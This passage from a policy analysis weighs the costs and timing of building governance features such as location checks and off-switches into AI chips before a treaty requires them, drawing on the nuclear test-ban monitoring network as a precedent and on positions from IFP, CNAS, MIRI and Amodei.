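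By this measure, trials of location checks look less valuable than trials of almost anything else, because software mistakes are cheap to correct. If a mistake cost $10 million to fix, a 10 percent chance of avoiding it would be worth only $1 million, roughly what IAPS expects a software-only system to cost over several years. Most of the trials' value lies in what operators and officials learn about registers, repairs and missing replies, which any later feature will also depend on. The most expensive mistakes are in hardwired off-switches and in keys shared by several governments, but export control gives nobody a reason to test either. Governments would have to fund those trials separately and hold them before chipmakers finalize the circuits.

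## What preparation costs if the need never comes

Governments may pay for chip features, servers and trials and then never sign the treaty they were meant for. Their loss would be what they had spent, minus any benefit from other uses of the features. Published dollar estimates of these costs range from under $1 million to $100 million. Costs that grow with the number of chips sold could be far larger, and some have not been estimated.

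### What each part costs

Research on governance features is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, attacks on existing hardware, and workshops. The table gives sourced figures for the other costs.

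| Cost | Estimate | When someone pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One philanthropic research programme | $2 million to $10 million | Once | Longview Philanthropy |
| A concentrated FlexHEG research effort | $10 million to $100 million | Once | Petrie and Aarne |
| Design work at chip firms | No estimate | For each chip generation | – |
| Chip area for an off-switch | About 0.5 percent | On every chip | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* |
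| Computing power lost to encryption | 0.5 to 11 percent, depending on the traffic encrypted | While the feature is on | Petrie and Aarne |
| Software location checks | Under $1 million for several years | Mostly recurring | IAPS |
| Federal staff for the Chip Security Act | $12 million through 2031 | Every year | Congressional Budget Office |
| Licensing servers, key storage and chip audits | No estimate | Every year | – |
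| Lost sales and trust | No estimate | Every year | – |

The missing figure for design work matters mainly because that work could delay a chip's release. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an add-on enclosure and processor would take 12 to 50 person-years, which would cost $6 million to $25 million at $500,000 per person-year. A chipmaker that puts the feature in its own silicon also risks shipping late. If buyers spend $300 billion a year on AI chips, a round number for illustration, a one-month delay to every new chip would postpone $25 billion of sales, though some buyers would take older chips in the meantime.

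On the same assumption, each percent of lost computing power costs buyers $3 billion a year. Encrypting only the traffic that leaves a server would cost $1.5 billion, and encrypting all memory traffic would cost $33 billion. A dormant feature avoids most of this cost, because circuits that are switched off take up space without slowing the chip. The off-switch takes up 0.5 percent of the chip's area, which might still be worth up to $1.5 billion a year if designers could have filled it with useful circuits.

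Licensing would also need continuous spending. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends certified security hardware and guarded sites for the signing keys. It recommends that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits to check that nobody has secretly altered them. Auditors would have to repeat this for every new design.

Governance features could either raise or lower chip sales. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls on high-end AI chips cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If officials could check how buyers use the chips, they might lift some of these controls, and American firms could sell more. Critics expect the features to drive buyers to Chinese suppliers instead. With annual sales of $300 billion, a 1 percent change is $3 billion a year, more than all the research in the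 table would cost.

### Twenty years of work before a test ban

The closest precedent for building verification before a treaty is the work on detecting nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from the rival blocs met in Geneva to study whether they could detect violations of a test ban. The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismic sensors. Governments never built the network, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work.

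Experts kept meeting occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would achieve little without a standing group and a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which began small trials in 1978. At each seismic station, analysts measured the day's signals by eye, and their countries sent the results to one another by telex over the weather services' network.

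Three global tests followed. In 1984 the participants exchanged mostly short summaries like these. In 1991 they also exchanged the full recordings and analysed them at experimental centres in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. The third test ran from January 1995 to February 2000, overlapping with the treaty negotiations. More than 50 countries took part, and a prototype data centre in Virginia catalogued 99,212 seismic events. By early 2002 the group's software was running in Vienna, at the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the CTBTO).

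Governments took part in this work without agreeing to a ban. A Conference on Disarmament report on the second global test lists American, Soviet, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, Iranian and Egyptian experts among the contributors. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and only 35 had by September 2025. Scientists from seven of the other nine, counting the Soviet Union as Russia, had contributed to the technical work.

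### What the network cost and what it returned

Member countries built the monitoring network anyway. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned stations and 14 of 16 laboratories, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record shock waves in the ground or sound in the oceans and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The CTBTO's monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. Its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 22 seismic stations helped locate the first test and 189 the last. The area in which analysts could place the explosion shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres, partly because the last explosion was much larger.

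The same document puts the organisation's total budget from 1997 through 2025 at $3.15 billion, or about $108 million a year. About 18 percent of that, $558 million, went into building and upgrading stations. CTBTO (2022) has called the network a "one-billion dollar investment", which probably leaves out much of the cost of running the organisation. Neither figure includes all spending by national governments, which pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations on their territory.

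Keeping the CTBTO's nuclear-test monitoring network ready costs much more than building it did. The organisation had 340 staff in July 2025, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to need about ten. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace ageing equipment and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to. Its 2026 budget is $139 million, the same as the year before. By August 2026 funding problems were threatening the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

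Governments have kept paying for three decades partly because they have never been able to rule out the treaty taking effect. Chip features could leave them in the same position. A government that budgets only for design and installation would then underestimate its regret, because it might still be paying for servers, keys and drills long after a treaty had become unlikely.

Some of the preparation has not yet served its purpose. The organisation has trained about 240 stand-in inspectors and held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but no country can ask it to inspect a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

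But the recordings have had many other uses. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, member countries let the organisation send data directly to tsunami warning centres, and 22 countries had signed agreements to receive it by the end of 2025. CTBTO's *Civil and Scientific Applications* reports that Japanese authorities credited the data with helping them issue timely warnings in March 2011. The stations then tracked radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima reactors. In 2017 two ocean stations detected an unusual signal from near the last known position of a missing Argentine submarine, and searchers found the wreck nearby a year later. Researchers have also used the data to study whales, icebergs and the monsoon.

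### What carries over to chips

The nuclear test-monitoring network is a poor guide to the cost of chip governance features because its seismic stations are separate from what they monitor. They can detect an underground explosion from other countries whether or not the tester cooperates, and a broken station does not stop anyone's work. A governance feature is built into the chip it monitors, so it takes up chip area and reduces performance. The chip's owner can attack it, and may lose computing power if it fails. With the illustrative $300 billion of chip sales, a 1 percent loss of performance would cost about as much in one year as the test-ban organisation's whole budget for 29 years.

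Inspectors can replace monitoring devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power sensors, without replacing the chips, and governments can remove them if no treaty comes. But the devices still have to be in the owner's data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose putting special-purpose devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that all sides have checked and can trust with confidential calculations. They judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Most of the money spent on that effort would be lost without a treaty, since few customers besides treaty partners need a data centre that rival governments trust.

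The protections on nuclear test monitoring equipment do carry over to AI chips. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* explains that the planned stations and laboratories are in 89 countries, so some belong to the governments they help to monitor. Each station therefore adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment enclosures detect tampering. Remote attestation and tamper-evident chips rely on the same two ideas.

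The test-ban scientists also had an easier target, because explosions send out the same kinds of waves however much technology changes. They could replace telex with satellite links and keep measuring the same thing, but a new way of training AI could change what a chip feature needs to measure. They also had 20 years, while some forecasts of advanced AI leave only one or two.

How preparation affects diplomacy probably depends on the treaty. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control. The test ban shows that verification can be ready for decades without bringing a treaty into force. If doubts about cheating are the main obstacle to an AI treaty, chip features could remove it, but they would help much less if governments didn't want the limits.

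### Uses that pay without a treaty

Other uses of chip features reduce the regret if no treaty comes. Their value does not depend on a treaty, so the build-now rule subtracts all of it from the cost. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a total cost and harm of $5 billion required a 3 percent chance of a treaty to break even. If catching smugglers and finding stolen chips were worth $2 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 2 percent.

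Owners would value some of these uses. An operating licence makes a stolen chip worthless once its allowance runs out. Longview also invited designs that limit how fast data can leave a machine. A large AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so AI developers have good reason to pay for a limit that would slow down a thief trying to copy one.

Other uses only move money from one party to another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chipmakers could use these mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for example by stopping customers from training AI on cheap gaming chips. That might persuade Nvidia to include them, but customers would lose roughly what Nvidia gained, so Nvidia's gain should not count as a saving for society.

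These uses lower the regret only for the parts they need. Keys shared between rival governments, for example, would be almost entirely wasted if no treaty came, even if the location servers and chip register proved useful.

The other uses may also distort the design. Seismic recordings made to detect explosions work equally well for tsunami warnings, so the nuclear monitoring network needed no redesign, but users of chip features need different things. Police looking for stolen chips need an address. Longview thinks export control needs only the country, and asked for location checks accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometres. A treaty partner mainly needs proof of what the chips compute.

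Early customers also determine which attackers engineers plan for. Longview's call divides possible cheaters into three groups. It assumes that inspectors can check ordinary companies without special hardware, and that nobody can reliably stop a government that breaks the rules openly. It targets the third group, cheaters who fear being caught. Smugglers fit that description well. A treaty partner might cheat secretly at first, then attack the chips openly if it decided to leave the treaty. A design good enough for smugglers could fail then, and governments would need other ways to respond.

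Longview prioritized firmware and retrofits over new silicon because it wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. That is the right choice for catching smugglers soon. But if every funder reasons this way, nobody will pay for designs that take longer to develop, which a treaty might need.

### Costs that are not money

Having governance features ready could make a poor rule easier to adopt. If chips can already count training operations, officials may choose a limit on operations because they can enforce it, even if the danger depends on something else. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model stayed below a limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk. Ready features also make good rules easier to adopt, so the net effect depends on how well officials choose. If a quarter of the additional rules were bad, and each did as much harm as a good one did good,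 the net benefit would be half of what it would be if all of them were good.

Having these features ready could also convince leaders that the problem is solved. A government that believes it can stop every AI chip might let companies take greater risks. If the off-switch then failed, or the dangerous system was running on chips without one, the government would be worse off than if it had never relied on the switch. The risk is greater with dormant features than with others, since people may go years without seeing them fail.

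There is little evidence on how large either effect would be. The test ban offers some reassurance about complacency. Its monitoring network has worked for many years, yet in August 2026 the European Union was still urging countries to ratify the treaty without delay. But seismic stations clearly cannot prevent a nuclear test, and North Korea kept testing after the network detected its first test. An off-switch is meant to prevent harm, so leaders could more easily trust it too much.

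## How far to prepare before the law requires it

Preparing a chip feature takes about seven steps, and a government can stop after any of them. Officials write down what they want to verify and who might cheat. Engineers publish prototypes, outside teams attack them, and companies agree on a standard. Chipmakers then build dormant support for the feature into new chips, a few data centres run a version that only reports, and someone activates the feature. As in Majd and Pindyck's model of long projects, each payment buys the right to make the next one.

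| Step | Lead time saved | Cost | How reversible | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | About 1 year | Staff time | Fully | Steers rules towards whatever chips can count |
| Open prototypes | About 1 year | $10 million to $100 million | Fully | Gives attackers a design to study |
| Adversarial testing | 6 months to 1 year | Up to tens of millions of dollars | Fully | False confidence if the attackers were weak |
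| Published standard | 2 years or more | Engineers' time | Hard once products depend on it | Locks in a poor design |
| Dormant hook in silicon | About 5 years | Up to $1.5 billion a year | Only for chips not yet made | Buyers' distrust, flaws nobody can repair |
| Reporting-only pilot | Most of the last year, on the chips in the pilot | Under $1 million for location checks, far more for checks on computation | Easy to switch off, but leaked data stays leaked | Exposes sites and customers |
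| Activation | The last 6 weeks to 6 months | Up to $3 billion a year, plus lost sales | Quick if the key holders agree | Wrongful shutdowns, abuse by the key holders |

These figures are rough, and the savings can't be added together because engineers can do some of the steps at the same time. The two largest costs assume chip sales of $300 billion a year. The testing figure comes from IFP, which notes that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

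The fifth step, building a dormant hook into the chips, is the biggest jump in cost and commitment. A government can complete the earlier steps for a few hundred million dollars at most and then drop the effort, while a dormant hook costs more than that every year and stays in every chip that ships with it. The fifth step also saves more time than any other. Features that need no new silicon skip it, which is why Nvidia can already run a reporting-only version of location checks.

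### Where each group would stop

Chipmakers would stop short of any requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association complains that on-chip mechanisms are untested, which is a good argument against a mandate now but also for paying to test them. Nvidia plans to require location software of some of its customers, which suggests that it objects less to the software than to a government requiring it. The bill would not force much on Nvidia anyway, since the toughest option in the draft is timed pings, according to Newsroom America.

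CSET would leave any mandate until after its testing period, and would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body doesn't exist yet. The obvious candidate is BIS, the export-control agency, but Avellar describes it as held back by a small budget and outdated technology, and expects that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not be enough. Private auditors could do some of the checking, but nobody has set up a system to accredit them. A government that mandated a feature today might therefore not have time to read the reports it received.

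IFP goes further, but only supports steps that target only serious and irreversible harms, cost little or pay off even if automated AI research turns out to be safe, don't penalise cautious companies, don't slow the spread of existing AI, and don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Research and testing easily meet these conditions. It is harder to reconcile governance hardware in every chip with the low-cost condition, or an off-switch with the condition about misuse.

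IFP's verification plan accordingly ends with a pilot. A consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would define what to verify, build shared testbeds, and construct one fully verifiable data centre. The plan also includes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster to run real AI work on. The teams would make mock agreements with one another, such as a promise to run models but not train them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP admits that no contest will attract attacks as strong as those of a national intelligence agency.

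IFP's last two recommendations cover diplomacy. Recommendation 22 is that Washington use its AI risk dialogue with China, which began in September 2026, to discuss which verification technologies each side would use and whether the two governments or a third party would do the auditing. Recommendation 23 is that countries with national AI institutes build verification skills together and include countries outside their existing network, such as China. IFP lists both under creating option value, and neither commits anyone to a limit.

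This diplomacy is in tension with the consortium. IFP concedes that American involvement in the research could make foreign governments trust the results less, but judges that speed matters more. The seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban worked with Soviet experts from early on, but they had twenty years. A low-risk compromise would be to share the written requirements with Chinese experts at the start, since those contain no secrets worth protecting, and leave the joint engineering until later.

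IFP does support one active feature, location checks, and asks Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. Its reasons don't depend on a treaty. Location checks would reduce smuggling and might let the government approve more exports to allies.

CNAS would extend preparation to the chips themselves. In 2024 it asked the White House to set up a working group, led by NIST, to get governance mechanisms into all data-centre AI chips under export control. It proposed rewarding chipmakers with market access, an idea modelled on governments' promises to buy vaccines that don't exist yet. The Commerce Department would commit in advance that, if a company built a specified set of security features, it would leave certain countries free of new controls or relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost taxpayers nothing and give Nvidia a reason to begin before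 any law passes.

The scheme is weakest if someone breaks the feature later, because the government can withdraw its promise but can't get back the chips already exported. CNAS would limit the damage by basing each chip's permitted destinations on its security, so that chips with easily defeated features could go only to low-risk markets, and by paying outsiders to look for flaws first. That helps, but the whole scheme then depends on adversarial testing, so Commerce should not make the commitment until it has the results.

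Sceptics of on-chip methods would spend the money elsewhere. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, stresses the limits of these methods. He and Janet Egan argued in a commentary for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. A cloud company that owns the chips can end a customer's access without any special circuit, and ending access is most of the purpose of an operating licence. Heim has also proposed a trusted computing cluster for verification, which IFP adapts in its plan for a highly secure government data centre. IFP cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million. Renting doesn't cover chips that China makes or already has, so it is a much better substitute for chip features in export control than in a treaty.

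MIRI would support the fullest preparation. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments should be able to monitor, evaluate and restrict frontier AI before anyone agrees to halt it, and that the same ability would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. But MIRI's researchers rely more on finding chips and inspecting data centres than on chip features, so they could accept delays in those features more easily than their goal suggests.

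Amodei wants laws but doesn't ask for any chip features. His November 2026 essay outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and that the agency Amodei has in mind could block a training run inside a company as well as a release. People would do the verification, and in September Amodei called evaluators with employee-like access the key step for checking any commitment to slow down.

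This may be enough for American companies, and it would be available years before new chips. It isn't clear that it would work in a Chinese laboratory that refuses to admit foreign evaluators. Amodei's September plan leaves that problem to its third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, and says only that they should take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei's preferences also affect which chip feature would be useful. According to Parekh, Amodei would now rather block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards than cap the computing power used for research. A counter of training operations can't show whether a model has passed such a threshold. An international version of the waiting period would need proof of which model is helping with research. Amodo's targets include a similar claim, that the model running on certain chips is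 a specific one that has passed agreed tests. A chipmaker that hardwired a training counter in 2026 might have built the wrong thing for the most prominent proposal of the year. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, so writing those requirements is the most neglected step as well as the cheapest.

### The build-now rule at three stopping points

The build-now rule compares the expected benefit of an early start, p × q × u × V, with the extra cost plus the expected harm, C + H. The earlier illustrative values are a 20 percent chance that the need arises (p), a 30 percent chance that the feature works, gets used and beats the substitutes (u), and an averted loss of $1 trillion (V). With these values, the expected benefit is $60 billion times q, the gain in readiness.

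To find q, suppose again that the need is five years away on average and that warnings last one year on average. If a project takes L years in total, and R of those years remain when the warning comes, the chance of being ready is

e^(−L/5) × e^(−R)

Under the prototypes-only option, engineers build and test sealed enclosures for chips already in data centres, then stop. The whole job takes three years, the slow end of Petrie and Aarne's range, and two years of work remain after the prototypes. The chance of being ready is 0.55 × 0.14, or about 7 percent. A government that did nothing until the warning would have all three years of work still to do and about a 3 percent chance of being ready.

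**Dormant silicon.** Chipmakers also build a complete but disabled function into every new chip. This takes six years, three for the design and three for the chips to spread. The remaining work on keys, servers and legal authority takes six months and can overlap with the spread. The government can still fall back on the enclosures, so the silicon adds only the cases in which the need comes after six years and the warning lasts between six months and two years. They account for 0.30 × 0.47, or 14 percentage points, bringing the total to about 22 percent.

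**Active features.** The same chips ship with the feature turned on, so it is in place however short the warning. This adds 26 percentage points to the prototypes' 7, for a total of about 33 percent.

The costs come from the same sources as those for the ladder. Prototypes cost $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range. Dormant features add $1.5 billion a year for five years in lost chip area, and active features add the same amount again for the computing power that encryption uses. An active feature carries the same 3 percent chance of a $1 trillion abuse used earlier. The figure for a dormant feature is a guess that abuse is a tenth as likely as long as several parties must agree to switch it on.

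| Stopping point | q | Benefit | Extra cost | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 5% | $2.8 billion | $0.1 billion | About zero | +$2.7 billion |
| Dormant silicon | 19% | $11.3 billion | $7.6 billion | $3 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Active features | 31% | $18.4 billion | $15.1 billion | $30 billion | −$26.7 billion |

With these values, prototypes rank first and active features are a bad idea. Prototypes' lead over dormant silicon is too small to decide between them, but their return per dollar is much higher. Prototypes return about $28 for each dollar of cost and harm, while dormant silicon returns slightly more than $1.

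The ranking changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Prototypes only | Dormant silicon | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$2.7 billion | +$0.7 billion | −$26.7 billion |
| 50 percent chance of the need | +$6.9 billion | +$17.7 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Need two years away on average | +$1.0 billion | −$8.0 billion | −$41.4 billion |
| No chance of abuse | +$2.7 billion | +$3.7 billion | +$3.3 billion |
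| Disaster and abuse both ten times as costly | +$28.1 billion | +$75.7 billion | −$130.7 billion |

The choice between prototypes and dormant silicon depends mainly on how likely the need is and how soon it comes. Dormant silicon becomes the better choice once the need is more than about 25 percent likely. Forecasting AI Futures' two estimates of the probability of a treaty, 15 and 30 percent, fall on either side of that threshold. Someone who expects the need within a couple of years should stop at prototypes, because the chips would usually arrive too late.

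How active features rank depends mostly on the chance of abuse. They come last in every case with a 3 percent chance of abuse. With a 1 percent chance of abuse and a 50 percent chance that the features will be needed, they narrowly beat dormant silicon, at about $21 billion against $20 billion.

MIRI would insist that the stakes are very high. Stakes that high make the case for dormant silicon much stronger but don't do the same for active features, because the potential harm from abuse grows along with the potential disaster. In the last row, active features are better than dormant ones only if the chance of abuse is below about 0.7 percent. This fits MIRI's position fairly well, since an Off Switch is a capacity that exists before anyone uses it.

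The calculation probably undervalues prototypes, because it assumes that a government that stops at prototypes never goes further. The government could wait to see how well the feature works in the prototypes before deciding whether to build it into silicon, though it would finish later.

None of this applies to location checks for export control. They need no new silicon and already have a use, so they can go ahead on their own merits.

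### When to go further and when to stop

The first three steps don't need a trigger. Prototypes come out ahead in every row of the table, and written requirements and testing make them useful. But a government should set a limit on this work. If engineers have spent $100 million over two or three years and a red team with a smuggler's budget can still defeat every design, it should spend the remaining money on inspections, trusted clusters or devices outside the chip.

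Companies should start writing a standard once two prototypes from separate groups have survived attack by a team that chose its own methods and published its failures. The prototypes should also cost buyers no more than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess they would tolerate. A standard written earlier would probably repeat the mistake made with the Clipper chip.

Silicon needs the clearest trigger because it is the first expensive step. The best trigger would be evidence that a rival government wants to verify something specific. If the dialogue between Washington and Beijing produced a shared list of claims that both sides wanted to check, p would rise and chipmakers would know what to build. An agreement only to hold more talks shouldn't count.

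If the Chip Security Act passes this month, the Commerce Department's assessment could provide a second trigger. A finding that a stronger mechanism is feasible and survives attack would justify a hook. But waiting the full two years for the assessment would cut the chance of being ready by about a third, which is another reason for Commerce to publish early findings.

The reporting-only pilot should wait for an agreement on who holds the keys and who may read the reports. It should expand only if honest operators pass the checks nearly all the time, because otherwise their missed checks would hide those of smugglers.

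Activation should require a signed agreement or an emergency law, along with a recent drill showing that the feature still works. Governments could use AI capabilities to decide when to start preparing that law. IFP gives examples of possible danger thresholds, though it doesn't propose them as rules. One is an AI system that finds an efficient attack on a major encryption method such as RSA or AES. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses on 5 December but didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how close those weaknesses come to this example. A threshold that only the companies can check is a poor trigger for a government, which is a good reason to have the evaluators in place first.

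Some events should lead a government to scale back its preparations. If officials used the chip register to put pressure on a trading partner, there would be evidence about the chance of abuse, and in the basic case dormant silicon stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches only about 0.4 percent. If makers outside the scheme came to supply a fifth of new computing power, new silicon would do little for a treaty that excluded them. If negotiators chose network taps and inspected data centres, chipmakers should leave the hook out of the next generation, because each further year of including it would cost up to $1.5 billion for a function that nobody planned to use.
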